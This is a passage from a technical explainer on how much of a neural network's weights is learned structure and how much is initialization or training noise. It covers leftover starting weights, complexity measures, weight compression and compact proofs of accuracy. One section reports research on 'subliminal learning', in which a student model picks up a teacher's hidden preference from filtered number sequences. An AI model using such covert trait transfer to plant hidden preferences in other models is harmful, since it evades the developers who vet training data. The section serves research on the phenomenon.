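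The method's more impressive detection rates come from testing whether one model descends from another that was already fully trained. Across 58 public models, the method had a 99.2 percent chance of ranking a true descendant above an unrelated model, and it still linked Code Llama to Llama 2 after 500 billion tokens of further training (p = 0.002). These results show that a descendant resembles its trained parent, but they provide little evidence about the random values the parent started with. Two existing methods that compare weights did equally well on the 58 models.

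The four-seed experiment shows that the starting values still influence the model after training on 10 billion tokens. But those values may have affected the course of training and then disappeared from the weights, as with the text classifier that Suzuki and colleagues trained.

Agreement across seeds doesn't prove that a pattern was learned from the data, because the runs also share an architecture. Trained language models often give the first token of a text far more attention than its meaning warrants. Li and colleagues trace this to a difference present before training. Attention averages over all tokens so far, so the first token's values vary more than those of later tokens. When they rescaled the outputs to even this out, the extra attention almost disappeared and the model predicted text about equally well. The rescaling stayed in place throughout training, so the experiment doesn't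 isolate the effect of the initial state, but it does show that the architecture can make a pattern recur in every run.

### Traits that pass between models with a shared start

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a preference to another through data that seems unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard anything that isn't a number and train a "student" model on the rest. The student then says "cat" more often than before when asked for its favorite animal. In the original experiments, the preference transferred when teacher and student came from the same model, and mostly failed to transfer otherwise.

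The shared start in these experiments is usually a fully trained model. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a version with digit classifiers that share a random start instead. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits, without any training on its extra outputs. The student starts from the same weights and trains only on random noise images, learning to copy the teacher's extra outputs. Cloud and colleagues found that three extra outputs were enough for the student to classify more than half of the digits correctly.

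A two-weight example shows why a student tends to follow its teacher when both start from the same weights. Suppose the extra output is a + 2b, and learning digits moves the teacher's weights by (1, 0), which raises its extra output by 1. The student starts from the same a and b and raises its own output by moving along the gradient, (1, 2), which has a positive component along the teacher's displacement. More generally, if J is the matrix that converts small weight changes into changes in the extra outputs, and Δ is the teacher's displacement, the student's first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The inner product of JᵀJΔ with Δ is |JΔ|², which is never negative. A student with a different start would also have to cancel the difference between the two starts, which could push its weights along Δ or against it.

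This guarantee covers small displacements and a single step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) found that the alignment in the digit experiment stayed weak but positive throughout training and helped cause the transfer.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared initialization is necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* tested this by varying the initialization and the data separately. The table gives the share of students whose preference for the animal was stronger than every control student's, then the median increase in those students' probability of naming it. "Data" means the data order for Pythia and the training corpus for OLMo.

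| Teacher and student share | Pythia-160M | OLMo-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Start and data | 97%, up 35.3 points | 86%, up 9.6 points |
| Start only | 47%, up 6.0 points | 37%, up 2.1 points |
| Data only | 16%, up 1.9 points | 48%, up 3.4 points |
| Neither | 19%, up 0.8 points | 37%, up 2.5 points |

Chance alone would rarely produce a share above 6 percent in any row, so a shared start isn't necessary for compatibility. It clearly helped in Pythia, but in OLMo, pairs that shared only a start did no better than pairs that shared nothing. Sharing both start and data had by far the largest effect in each family, which suggests that compatibility depends mostly on the particular combination of the two. This corresponds to V_mix in the earlier calculation.

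Transfer is therefore a poor test of common origin, because it can occur between models that don't share an origin and can fail between identical ones. Nief and colleagues found that transfer depended on the wording of the prompt and disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of a small add-on. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reported transfer with all the weights trained.

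In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the teacher's instruction acts much like adding one fixed vector to its hidden values, and that the student picks up the trait by learning a similar vector. Vectors from one model mostly didn't help predict another model's numbers. The rainbow model suggests a plausible reason, which is that initialization fixes the rotation of a network's internal coordinates, so the same vector can mean different things in two networks. Nobody has tested this connection. If it holds, initialization can still determine the coordinates that all later learning uses, even after the initial values are gone.

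### Randomness that learning creates

Networks often have to represent more features than they have hidden units, which is called superposition. The features can't all have perpendicular directions, so they interfere. Physicists call a system frustrated when, as here, it can't meet all its constraints at once. For example, three magnets that can each point up or down are frustrated if every pair has lower energy when its magnets point in opposite directions. At most two of the three pairs can do so, and six of the eight possible arrangements tie for the lowest energy. With thousands of features, the number of nearly equal arrangements is enormous, and most of them look irregular. According to the frustration account, training ends in one of these, and its irregularity looks like noise.

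A toy experiment supports part of this. A network with 1,024 hidden units was trained on effectively unlimited data to remove noise from inputs in which only two or three of 3,072 entries were on. Its trained weights formed clusters, with input weights near 0 or about 1.5 in magnitude, and scattered irregularly within each cluster. A second network had the same number of weights but more hidden units than inputs. Its weights settled on five values, with almost no scatter.

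The comparison suggests that crowding is the likely cause of the scatter. A shortage of data can't explain it, and random initialization alone isn't enough, because the uncrowded network was also initialized randomly. But the experiment didn't vary the initialization and the data order separately, so it doesn't show which of them determined the arrangement.

The scatter within the clusters is mostly not noise. Suppose feature A uses three hidden units in the pattern (1, 1, 0) and feature B uses (1, 0, 1). Reading out A with the tidy weights (1/2, 1/2, 0) gives 1 when only A is present, but also gives 1/2 when only B is. The weights (1/3, 2/3, −1/3) give 1 for A and 0 for B. These untidy values follow entirely from how the two patterns overlap, and rounding them to the tidy ones would make the readout respond to B again. In the toy experiment, too, choosing which weights are positive, negative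 or zero usually leaves only one best setting for the rest. The scatter also had some visible structure, although the theory behind the experiment predicts a plain bell curve.

The pattern of positive, negative and zero weights is a better candidate for noise. A randomly chosen pattern explained the learned solutions well, so there may be no reason training found this particular one and no short rule that describes it. It is noise in that sense, but the network depends on it, and so does every weight that compensates for its overlaps. The evidence comes from one artificial task, with an unusual nonlinearity and loss chosen to suit the theory. With a more standard nonlinearity and loss, the weights formed correlated groups that the simple theory doesn't cover.

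### How to read a random-looking component

| Likely source | Across matched runs | When replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover initialization | Stays the same when only the data order changes, and equals the saved start times the decay factor s | Harmless unless other weights have adapted to it |
| Training noise | Changes with the data order even from the same start, and doesn't resemble the start | Fresh noise with the same statistics works as well |
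| Arbitrary but learned choice | Differs between runs that perform equally well | Fails alone, but works if the connected weights change to match |

A component that recurs across different starting values and data orders isn't random, though it may come from the architecture. A component that depends on the starting values still needs the earlier comparison with s times those values, because they can also determine which arrangement the network learns. Memorized facts usually belong in the last row, since networks trained on the same data can learn the same facts but store them differently.

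The connected weights can be changed to match when a rotation or reordering is enough, as in the wide scattering networks, but no general method exists for large language models. When only one trained network is available and its initial weights were not saved, the safest label for a random-looking component is "unexplained".

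## Counting structure and noise in bits

A count in bits shows how much there is to explain, which the label "unexplained" does not. An analyst can write out any rule, table or random-looking remainder as a file and measure its size. That size depends heavily on which details the file must reproduce and how long a computer may take to reproduce them.

### The shortest program that prints the weights

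The Kolmogorov complexity of a bit string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. A million zeros have a very short program, but a million coin flips almost certainly don't, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) states that fewer than one in 2^c strings have a program at least c bits shorter than the string itself. Fewer than one string in a million can therefore be shortened by 20 bits or more.

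No algorithm can compute K for every string. A compressed file and its decompressor together form a program that prints the original, so their combined size is an upper bound on K. Lower bounds are much harder. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that every formal proof system has a limit L such that the system can't prove K(x) > L for any particular string x, although K exceeds L for almost all long strings. According to Finzi and colleagues, L is often no more than a few thousand bits, so nobody can prove that a given 30-megabyte weight file is incompressible.

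K counts noise along with structure, so random weights have the highest possible K for their size.

### Splitting the description in two

A two-part description first specifies a set of strings and then gives the position of x within that set. Suppose x has 1,000 bits, of which 100 are ones in random places. The first part, "1,000 bits with 100 ones", takes a few dozen bits. About 2^464 strings fit that description, so the second part takes 464 bits. The total is about 500 bits instead of 1,000, with the structure in the first part and the noise in the second. (ARC's surprise accounting adds up the cost of an explanation in a similar way.)

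Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988, is the length of the shortest description of a set in which x is a typical member. In the version that Finzi and colleagues use, x is typical of a set S if knowing S leaves almost no shortcut for finding x:

K(x given S) > log₂(size of S) − c

where c is a small allowance. The set of all 1,000-bit strings has an even shorter description than the set above, but x isn't typical of it, because x has a 500-bit description and a typical member needs about 1,000. The set that contains only x would qualify, but describing it takes as long as describing x.

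For coin flips, the set of all strings of the same length does qualify, so the sophistication is just the number of bits needed to state the length. In *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008) similarly proved that, by a closely related measure, an incompressible string of n bits has at most about log₂ n bits of structure, plus smaller terms. For a random file of 268 million bits, log₂ n is 28.

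The related measure is effective complexity, which the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd set out in *Information measures, effective complexity, and total information* (1996). Gell-Mann and Lloyd later defined it informally as "the length of a highly compressed description of its regularities". They replace the set with an ensemble, which gives each string a probability, and define:

total information = K(ensemble) + entropy(ensemble)

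The entropy is the average number of bits needed to pick out one member of an ensemble. In Ay and colleagues' formal version, an ensemble qualifies if x is typical of it and its total information is within a margin Δ of K(x). The effective complexity of x is the smallest K among the qualifying ensembles. If Δ is large enough, the ensemble of all strings of the same length as x qualifies for every x, so every x has low effective complexity.

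The analyst also decides what counts as a regularity. *Measuring complexity* (2019) notes that Gell-Mann and Lloyd themselves called the measure subjective for this reason. Ay and colleagues give the example of a scientist who considers a physical constant important and accepts only theories that predict its value. That scientist tends to find more structure in the universe than one who treats the value as an accident.

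The same choice arises with weights. Suppose a network has memorized 1,000 random yes-or-no labels. If the analyst requires only an ensemble in which the weights look typical, the labels may be counted as noise. If every member of the ensemble must also give the same 1,000 answers, the description of the ensemble has to contain those answers, which adds about 1,000 bits of structure even though the network's weights haven't changed.

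### A matrix with eight learned patterns

Suppose training adds a rank-8 update to the 4096-by-4096 matrix from earlier sections, whose random starting entries have standard deviation 1/64. At 16 bits per weight, the matrix takes up 33.6 MB. The update consists of eight patterns, each with 4,096 numbers for its input direction and 4,096 for its output direction. That makes 65,536 numbers, or 0.13 MB, which is 1/256 the size of the matrix.

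| Description | Size | Reproduces the matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| The update, the seed and the initialization code | 0.13 MB plus a short program | Yes |
| The update and "the rest is Gaussian with standard deviation 1/64" | 0.13 MB plus a few bytes | No, but it states all the structure |
| The update and every random entry, to the nearest hundredth of a standard deviation | about 18 MB | Yes, to that precision |

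The first description requires the seed. Without the seed, an analyst can still use the second description to generate new matrices with the same learned patterns but different noise. Such a matrix may not work in the network, because other layers may have adapted to the original random values.

The 18 MB in the last row depends on the rounding. A Gaussian value rounded to a hundredth of its standard deviation takes 8.7 bits on average, and each further bit of precision adds 2.1 MB to the noise but only 8 kB to the update. The amount of noise in a weight file therefore has no natural value in bits, and an analyst could make the file look almost entirely random by storing more decimal places.

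Real displacements also include the effects of weight decay and batch noise. Weight decay adds only one number to the description, the factor s by which the starting matrix has shrunk. Batch noise takes more bits to describe because it fills the whole matrix and the initialization seed doesn't reproduce it.

### Why almost nothing is noise given unlimited time

A program that repeats the training run does reproduce the batch noise. Given the training code, the data, all the seeds and hardware that always rounds the same way, it outputs the final weights exactly. K is therefore at most the combined size of these ingredients. For a language model, this bound may be no smaller than the size of the weights themselves, since the training text can take up more space than they do.

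AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned chess and other board games by playing against itself, without any training text. ARC points out that the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to determine everything about the network. A short program can therefore output megabytes of weights, so almost none of their bits are noise in Kolmogorov's sense.

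Almost none of these bits are structure either, because sophistication can't be much larger than K. It may be even smaller. Suppose the shortest program that prints the weights has k bits and runs for t steps, and consider the set of everything that k-bit programs can print within t steps. Stating k and t takes perhaps a few dozen bits, and the weights are a typical member of the set. Along similar lines, Ay and colleagues proved that if a string's effective complexity exceeds a certain threshold, computing the string from a short description must take an astronomically long time. Training runs are far shorter than that.

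An accounting method that finds neither noise nor structure in AlphaZero is useless for explaining how AlphaZero plays, because the method treats a program that takes thousands of hours to run on specialized chips as equivalent to its output. ARC suggests describing such a network with a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. The rules and the learning algorithm, which are short but extremely slow to run, would be at one end. The trained network, which is large but can evaluate a position in one pass, would be near the other. ARC thinks the series might be the advice that an estimator of the network's behavior needs, but calls the idea half-baked and doesn't yet fully understand any nontrivial example.

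### Noise under a time limit

A limit on computing time can make the initialization noise in the 4096-by-4096 matrix incompressible in practice. Suppose the seed is unknown but has only 32 bits. An analyst can try all 4.3 billion seeds, generate the first hundred weights from each, and look for a close match with the final matrix. At ten microseconds per seed, the search takes about 12 hours and reduces about 18 MB of apparent noise to four bytes. With a 64-bit seed, the same search would take nearly six million years. The random part of the matrix is equally compressible in Kolmogorov's sense in both cases, but the analyst can find only the 32-bit seed in a practical amount of time.

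Finzi and colleagues build the time limit into their definitions. They allow only programs that can, within T steps, both generate samples from a probability distribution and calculate the probability of any given string. For random data X, they choose the program P that minimizes

length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X))

The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of X, which measures its structure under the time limit. The second term is the time-bounded entropy of X, which measures its noise under the same limit.

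Pseudorandom numbers then count as noise. A secure generator stretches a k-bit seed into n bits that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin flips. By the classical measure, the output contains only k bits of information, but Finzi and colleagues proved that its time-bounded entropy is within a few bits of n and its epiplexity is close to a constant, apart from a negligible term for the tests' chance of telling the output from coin flips. This applies fairly directly to starting weights, because JAX, a software library for training networks, generates random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. The theorem doesn't cover generators with seeds short enough to guess.

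Experiments with cellular automata show how much the time limit matters. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of on-off cells, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbors. There are only 256 such rules, so eight bits specify any of them. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates:

- Under rule 15, the models soon predicted the result perfectly, and both epiplexity and entropy were low.
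- Under rule 30, the models made no progress, so the data had the highest possible entropy and no epiplexity.
- Under rule 54, the models kept improving slowly, and the data had substantial amounts of both.

A program with enough time could simulate any of the three rules exactly, so the unlimited-time measures would barely distinguish them.

More computing time usually reveals more structure, but it can also reduce the amount of structure a model needs to learn. In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that worked out the intermediate rows first. Above a certain compute budget, the step-by-step models did better and measured epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because these models had learned the short exact rule instead of a long list of approximate patterns.

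Epiplexity describes a source of data, so to apply it to weights, an analyst could treat the weights as the data and average over many training runs. The 0.13 MB would count as structure if every run learned the same rank-8 update, but as entropy if each run learned a different one, because no single program could store them all. Arbitrary choices that a network depends on would then count as noise, as in the experiment on crowded features in the previous section.

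### Measuring structure from a training run

Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by encoding the training process rather than compressing the finished weights, so the starting weights take only the few bytes needed to store a random seed. A huge network trained on a handful of examples has learned very little, but its finished weights are still mostly random numbers that an ordinary compressor can't shrink.

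The simpler of their two methods, prequential coding, uses the loss curve. Before each training step, the sender encodes the next piece of data using the current model's predictions, which takes as many bits as the model's loss on that piece. The receiver decodes it and performs the same training step. Suppose the loss falls steadily from 5 to 3 bits per token over the first million tokens, then stays at 3 for another nine million. The data take 4 + 27 = 31 million bits, but the final model could have encoded them in 30 million. The difference of one million bits is the estimate of how much the model learned, and it equals the area between the loss curve and the final loss.

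Both totals are upper bounds on the corresponding complexities, so subtracting one from the other can give a value that is too high or too low. The difference is therefore not a bound on anything, nor is it the size of any actual file that contains the model.

The second method does produce such a file. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) trains a "student" model on data it generates itself. The sender and receiver begin with identical copies of the student and a shared seed, so both can produce the same numbered list of samples. The sender also has a "teacher" model, usually one that is training on real data. At each step, the sender uses the teacher to choose a sample from the student's list and transmits only the sample's number. The receiver looks up the sample, trains its copy on it, and ends with exactly the same student.

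The number of bits needed depends on how much the two models disagree. If the student gives a coin a 50 percent chance of heads and the teacher gives it 75 percent, sending one of the teacher's flips directly takes 1 bit. Selecting from the student's own flips takes about 0.19 bits per flip, on average over a large batch. If the models agree, selecting takes almost no bits. The total length of the file is close to the divergence between teacher and student, summed over all steps.

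Qiu and colleagues tested this on models with 100 million parameters, trained on two billion tokens of text or images. The requential files were shorter than the 50 MB that the weights would take at 4 bits each. The full prequential code, which must also reproduce the training data, was longer than the 400 MB of weights at 32 bits. For language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, the requential code took about one bit per parameter, and fewer as models grew. Larger models also needed fewer bits in total than smaller ones to reach the same loss.

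These numbers are strong evidence that networks contain far less learned information than the size of their weight files suggests. But they describe the student, which only approximates a normally trained model. They also include some noise, because the student has to follow the random fluctuations in the teacher's training. Averaging the teacher's weights over time shortened the code. The count also includes anything the student learns and later forgets, because the code can only grow.

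Requential coding is currently useful for calculating a code length but impractical for sending a file, because choosing a sample can require generating about 2^KL candidates, where KL is the divergence in bits. Calculating the code length alone takes only about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training.

### Compressing the weights within an allowed loss

To measure structure in trained weights, an analyst can discard whatever hardly affects the loss and compress the rest. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to small transformers that learned arithmetic modulo 113. Such networks often show grokking, in which they memorize their training examples early but start answering new ones correctly only much later.

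The procedure replaces each weight matrix with a low-rank version where this saves space, rounds the numbers, and checks the loss on the training data. If the loss has changed by less than a tolerance ε, the standard program bzip2 compresses the result. An automatic search tries different ranks and rounding steps and keeps the smallest file.

These files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from naive compression. The file size rose as the networks memorized the training examples and fell as they began to generalize. Networks trained without regularization (methods such as weight decay that discourage complicated solutions) memorized the examples, never generalized, and stayed complex. When DeMoss and colleagues ran bzip2 on the raw weights, the file size hardly changed during training because the files were mostly noise. Rounding alone gave files about twice as large as the full procedure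 did, and for some networks their sizes did not show the rise and fall.

File size depends on the tolerance ε. Most of the results use ε = 1, which is a loose tolerance if the loss is in the usual natural-logarithm units. The probability a network gives the right answer could fall from almost 100 percent to about 37 percent and still be within it. Smaller tolerances produced larger files, but the rise and fall remained. File size grew roughly with the logarithm of 1/ε, as the local learning coefficient describes for very small tolerances.

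Part of the contrast between the two groups may come from leftover initialization. The regularized networks were trained with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, so by the formula from the displacement section, less than 1 percent of their starting values remained after 5,000 steps. A network trained without weight decay keeps all of its starting values, and coarsening can't remove the ones that other weights have adapted to. Leftover initialization wouldn't explain why complexity rises during memorization, since decay only removes starting values. But complexity could fall later both because the starting values are lost and because the network learns a simpler rule.

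### Counting from the starting weights

Random-subspace training limits the learned information in advance. Li, Farkhoor, Liu and Yosinski introduced it in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018). The final weights are

starting weights + P × z

where P is a fixed random matrix and z is a short list of numbers, the only ones that training adjusts. The researchers lengthen z until the network performs nearly as well as an ordinary one, and call the required length the intrinsic dimension. Seeds generate both the starting weights and P. A network with a million weights that needs 1,000 numbers in z therefore takes about 2 kB at 16 bits per number, instead of 2 MB.

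The intrinsic dimension method uses the seed-plus-update description with a random subspace in place of a low-rank update. It gives an upper bound on the description length of a network trained under that restriction, and shows that a compact solution exists. A network trained normally on the same task may contain much more information, so the intrinsic dimension doesn't measure the noise in its weights.

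Short descriptions also limit how badly a network can do on new data. Suppose a network has a description of L bits in a code chosen before training, and n independent training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a 10,000-bit description guarantees a gap of at most 24 percentage points. At about 173,000 bits, or 2.9 per example, the bound reaches 100 percentage points and guarantees nothing. The rank-8 update alone takes about a million bits. DeMoss and colleagues had only about 2,550 training examples for addition, so their coarsened networks would have had to fit into less than a kilobyte for the bound to guarantee anything, and none was small enough for a useful bound.

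Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained a useful bound for a small digit classifier in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds*. Their classifier adds random noise to its weights each time it runs, so the exact weights don't matter. The bound replaces L with the divergence between the noisy trained weights and a Gaussian distribution fixed before training. Centering that Gaussian on the starting weights keeps the initialization left in the trained weights from adding to the divergence.

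For equal noise σ on every weight and a Gaussian of the best width, the divergence is

½ × log₂(1 + D/σ²) bits per weight

where D is the average squared distance of the trained weights from the Gaussian's center. Suppose each of the eight patterns in the example matrix has a singular value of 2, and the layer tolerates noise a tenth as large as the starting weights. Measured from the starting weights, the matrix contains about 7 million bits, compared with 56 million when measured from zero. If the layer tolerates only a hundredth, the first figure rises to 53 million. Even the 7 million is much larger than the one million bits of the low-rank description, because this formula depends on how far the weights moved and ignores the pattern of the movement.

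Weight decay removes the advantage of encoding trained weights relative to their starting values, because once those values have decayed to nothing, the trained weights are usually farther from them than from zero. Requential coding avoids this problem because it starts from the initial weights and replays the training, so it works however little of them survives. Qiu and colleagues used it to calculate generalization bounds for language models with up to billions of parameters. Their bounds were tighter than those calculated by assuming that the same models could be quantized to 4 bits with no loss of accuracy, and their limit on the gap between training and test loss shrank as the models grew. When a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was tightest after about one pass and then grew worse, as expected if the model had begun to memorize the data.

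### Estimates from small programs

Two 2026 papers estimate Kolmogorov complexity directly from the weights. They use tables made by running huge numbers of tiny programs and counting how often they print each small pattern of zeros and ones. A pattern that many programs print counts as simple. The block decomposition method handles a larger grid by cutting it into small blocks, adding up the complexities of the distinct blocks, and adding the logarithm of the number of times each one occurs.

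*Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs* (Bakhtiarifard, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied this to 110 trained image models and found lower complexity than at random initialization. The method needs binary input, and reducing each weight to a single bit discards most of its information. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) instead rounds the weights to 8 bits and treats each bit position as a separate grid. In 100 image models, the reduction in complexity was greatest in the most significant bits. The estimated complexity also fell as models learned, rose during overfitting, and followed the delayed generalization in grokking.

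These trends are useful, but the absolute numbers can be far too low. A block of 4 by 4 bits has 65,536 possible patterns, and a single bit position of the 4096-by-4096 matrix contains over a million blocks. If the bits are random, nearly every pattern appears, about 16 times each. Even at 30 bits per distinct pattern, the estimate is only about 2 million bits, but a random grid of that size needs 16.8 million. The second paper warns of this saturation. Small blocks also miss patterns that span whole rows and columns, as the eight patterns in the example do.

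The lower complexity in the leading bits might also have a simpler cause than learned patterns. If rounding divides the range from the smallest to the largest weight into equal steps, one unusually large weight can leave nearly all the others in the lower half of the range, where they share the same first bit. Shuffling the weights and repeating the estimate would show how much of the reduction depends on their arrangement.

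The methods differ in what they measure and in which choices change the result:

| Method | What the number bounds | Precision | Allowed error | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarsening and bzip2 | Complexity of a similar network, from above | The search chooses the rounding | A larger ε gives a smaller file | A longer search can find a smaller file; unpacking is fast |
| Random subspace | Complexity of a network trained in the subspace, from above | Every extra bit applies to each number in z | A lower performance target allows a shorter z | The receiver must regenerate P |
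| Divergence from the start | Test error of a network with noisy weights, through the formula | Stored digits don't matter | More tolerated noise means fewer bits | No search for a shorter program |
| Prequential difference | Nothing strictly | Stored digits hardly matter | Depends on the final loss | One training run |
| Requential code | Complexity of the student, from above | Stored digits hardly matter | A student that follows the teacher less closely can need fewer bits | The receiver must repeat the student's training |
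| Small-program tables | Nothing strictly | Grows with the number of bit positions | Ignores the loss | The tables cover only small blocks |

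## How unexplained noise loosens proofs about a network

Although a description of a network's weights can omit the noise or replace it with a random seed, a proof about the network's behavior must account for every part of the weights, because any unexplained part might change the network's output.

A compact proof is a short computation on a network's weights that gives a lower bound on its accuracy, together with a mathematical argument that the bound is valid whatever the weights are. Zero is always a valid lower bound, but it is useless. Brute force gives the exact accuracy, but it requires running the network on every possible input. Someone who understands how the network works should be able to guarantee almost the true accuracy with far fewer operations than brute force.

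The computation uses the worst-case value for each part that the explanation leaves out. Suppose the explained part gives the right answer a lead of 3 points over the next-best answer. If the unexplained part can shift this lead by at most 2 points, the input counts as correct. If the analyst knows only that the shift is at most 4 points, the input counts as wrong, even if the network gets it right.

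### Picking the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 small transformers, each trained from a different seed to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks have a single attention layer of width 32 and on average get 99.92 percent of the 16.8 million possible sequences right. They attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copy the most-attended number to the output.

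The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. These are the average results for six of them:

| What the proof checks | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence (brute force) | 2^47 | 0.9992 |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2^25 | 0.953 |
| Pairs of numbers | 2^21 | 0.702 |
| Pairs, with a low-rank approximation of attention | 2^22 | 0.675 |
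| Pairs, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2^21 | 0.316 |
| The same, with a similar shortcut for the path that bypasses attention | 2^21 | 0.283 |

Checking three numbers at a time is enough because attention computes a weighted average. For example, if the network is correct on every sequence made of 60, a final 7, and copies of either 12 or 31, it must also be correct on the sequence 60, 12, 31, 7. This reduces the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

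Checking pairs takes even less compute, but it groups all the numbers well below the largest one and assumes the most harmful of them. The last two strategies also avoid multiplying out the attention matrices. This saves little compute here because the part of the network that copies numbers still needs a full matrix multiplication, but in a larger network the attention step alone would need much less compute.

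Compact proofs become more useful as inputs get longer. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, while the three-number method guarantees 88.4 percent accuracy in under two minutes.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from bounding related terms separately, not from noise. Suppose two terms in a score are y and −y, where y is a number from 0 to 63. Their sum is always zero, but bounding them separately gives a minimum of −63, because each term takes its worst value at a different y. Gross and colleagues reduced this kind of loss by moving the average effect of the shared number from one term into the other before bounding both. Without that step, the guarantee falls from 0.702 to 0.349.

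### Why small errors in the factors give a useless guarantee

The attention scores form a 64-by-64 matrix with an entry for every pair of numbers. Its largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next is about 13, so the matrix is almost entirely one pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores. An analyst who has the whole matrix can keep this pattern and easily bound the rest.

But the network stores the matrix as a product of four factors: the query matrix, the key matrix, and two versions of the embedding table. Multiplying them together takes a lot of computation, so the proofs that use the least compute try to avoid it. A proof can instead split each factor into one or two leading patterns and a remainder, work out the patterns exactly, and bound the product of the four remainders.

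The true effect of that product is small. In the network that the researchers examined most closely, it changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85, while increasing a number by 1 raises its score by about 7. The bounds on the same error vary enormously with the method:

| How the analyst bounds the error | Bound | Equivalent change in the number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out and look | 1.85 (exact) | 0.3 |
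| Multiply some factors, then bound the differences within rows | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Take the spectral norm of the full product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the four spectral norms | 43 | 6 |
| Bound the differences within rows, without multiplying any factors | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 390 |

Multiplying the remainders' spectral norms gives the spectral norm of their product only if each remainder sends its output in the direction that the next one stretches most. The real remainders don't line up this way. Their spectral norms multiply to about 30, but the spectral norm of their product is 7.6. The overestimate is even larger for the Frobenius norms, which count every direction. They multiply to more than 1,900, but the Frobenius norm of the product is about 12.

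If the error could be as large as 14 steps, the proof can cover a sequence only when the largest number exceeds every smaller number by at least 14. About 40 percent of sequences meet this condition, which accounts for most of the drop to a guarantee of about 0.3 in the right-hand column. An error of 390 steps would rule out every sequence, because no two numbers can differ by more than 63.

A comparison across the 151 networks supports the idea that the remainder loosens the proof. With one family of strategies, the guarantee was higher for networks whose attention matrix was closer to a single pattern, although the proofs were equally long. Closeness to a single pattern accounted for 41 percent of the variation in the guarantee. The networks also differ in other ways, so the correlation doesn't establish the cause.

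### Worst-case and typical sums

A simpler example shows how far the worst case can exceed the typical one. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points, and the explanation leaves out 1,000 independent errors, each equal to 0.01 or −0.01. In the worst case they all have the same sign and add up to 10, which would overturn the answer. Typically they mostly cancel, and their sum is about 0.01 × √1,000, or 0.3. If the signs are random and independent, the chance that the errors add up to 5 or more against the right answer is below 1 in 10^54. The answer is therefore almost certainly safe in practice, but a proof that has to allow for the worst case can't guarantee it.

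The analyst could check one input by adding up its 1,000 errors, but the errors change with the input, so checking every input this way is brute force. The probability of 1 in 10^54 doesn't prove that the errors cancel, because it applies to random draws and a trained network's weights are fixed. A short proof would need some reason why these particular errors cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short, understandable reason exists. The next section covers estimates that assume independence by default, which don't need such a reason but give no guarantee.

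The worst case can occur. Suppose the input consists of 1,000 switches and each one sets the sign of one error. Then one of the 2^1,000 possible inputs produces a total error of 10. An analyst who wants a guarantee against an attacker who can choose the input has to allow for this case. For a guarantee of average accuracy, the analyst could ignore it with almost no loss, but would first have to prove that such inputs are rare.

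### Does this noise come from initialization?

Gross and colleagues use "noise" for components that "defy mechanistic understanding and appear to us as" noise. Their results show that unexplained error loosens proofs. They did not trace that error to the starting weights, so the results don't show that noise left over from initialization has this effect.

Initialization is still a plausible source of the noise, because weight decay shrank the starting values by only about 3 percent. Training ran for 3,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01, so s is about 0.97 by the formula from the displacement section.

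The query and key remainders also look random. A random 32-by-32 matrix with the average query remainder's Frobenius norm, 4.43, would have a largest singular value of about 1.57, and the measured average is 1.53. This is consistent with leftover initialization, but batch noise would look the same.

The embedding remainders look less random. Their largest singular value is 3.8, while random matrices of the same size would have one of about 3.0. Gross and colleagues found a similar departure from randomness when they replaced the entries of all four remainders with random draws from the same distributions. The largest score difference was about 1.31 with the random entries and 1.85 with the real ones, a gap of about four standard deviations.

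The real errors were larger for larger numbers. The researchers suggest that a large maximum usually exceeds the next-largest number by more, so the network can tolerate more error there. If so, part of the "noise" reflects the training data.

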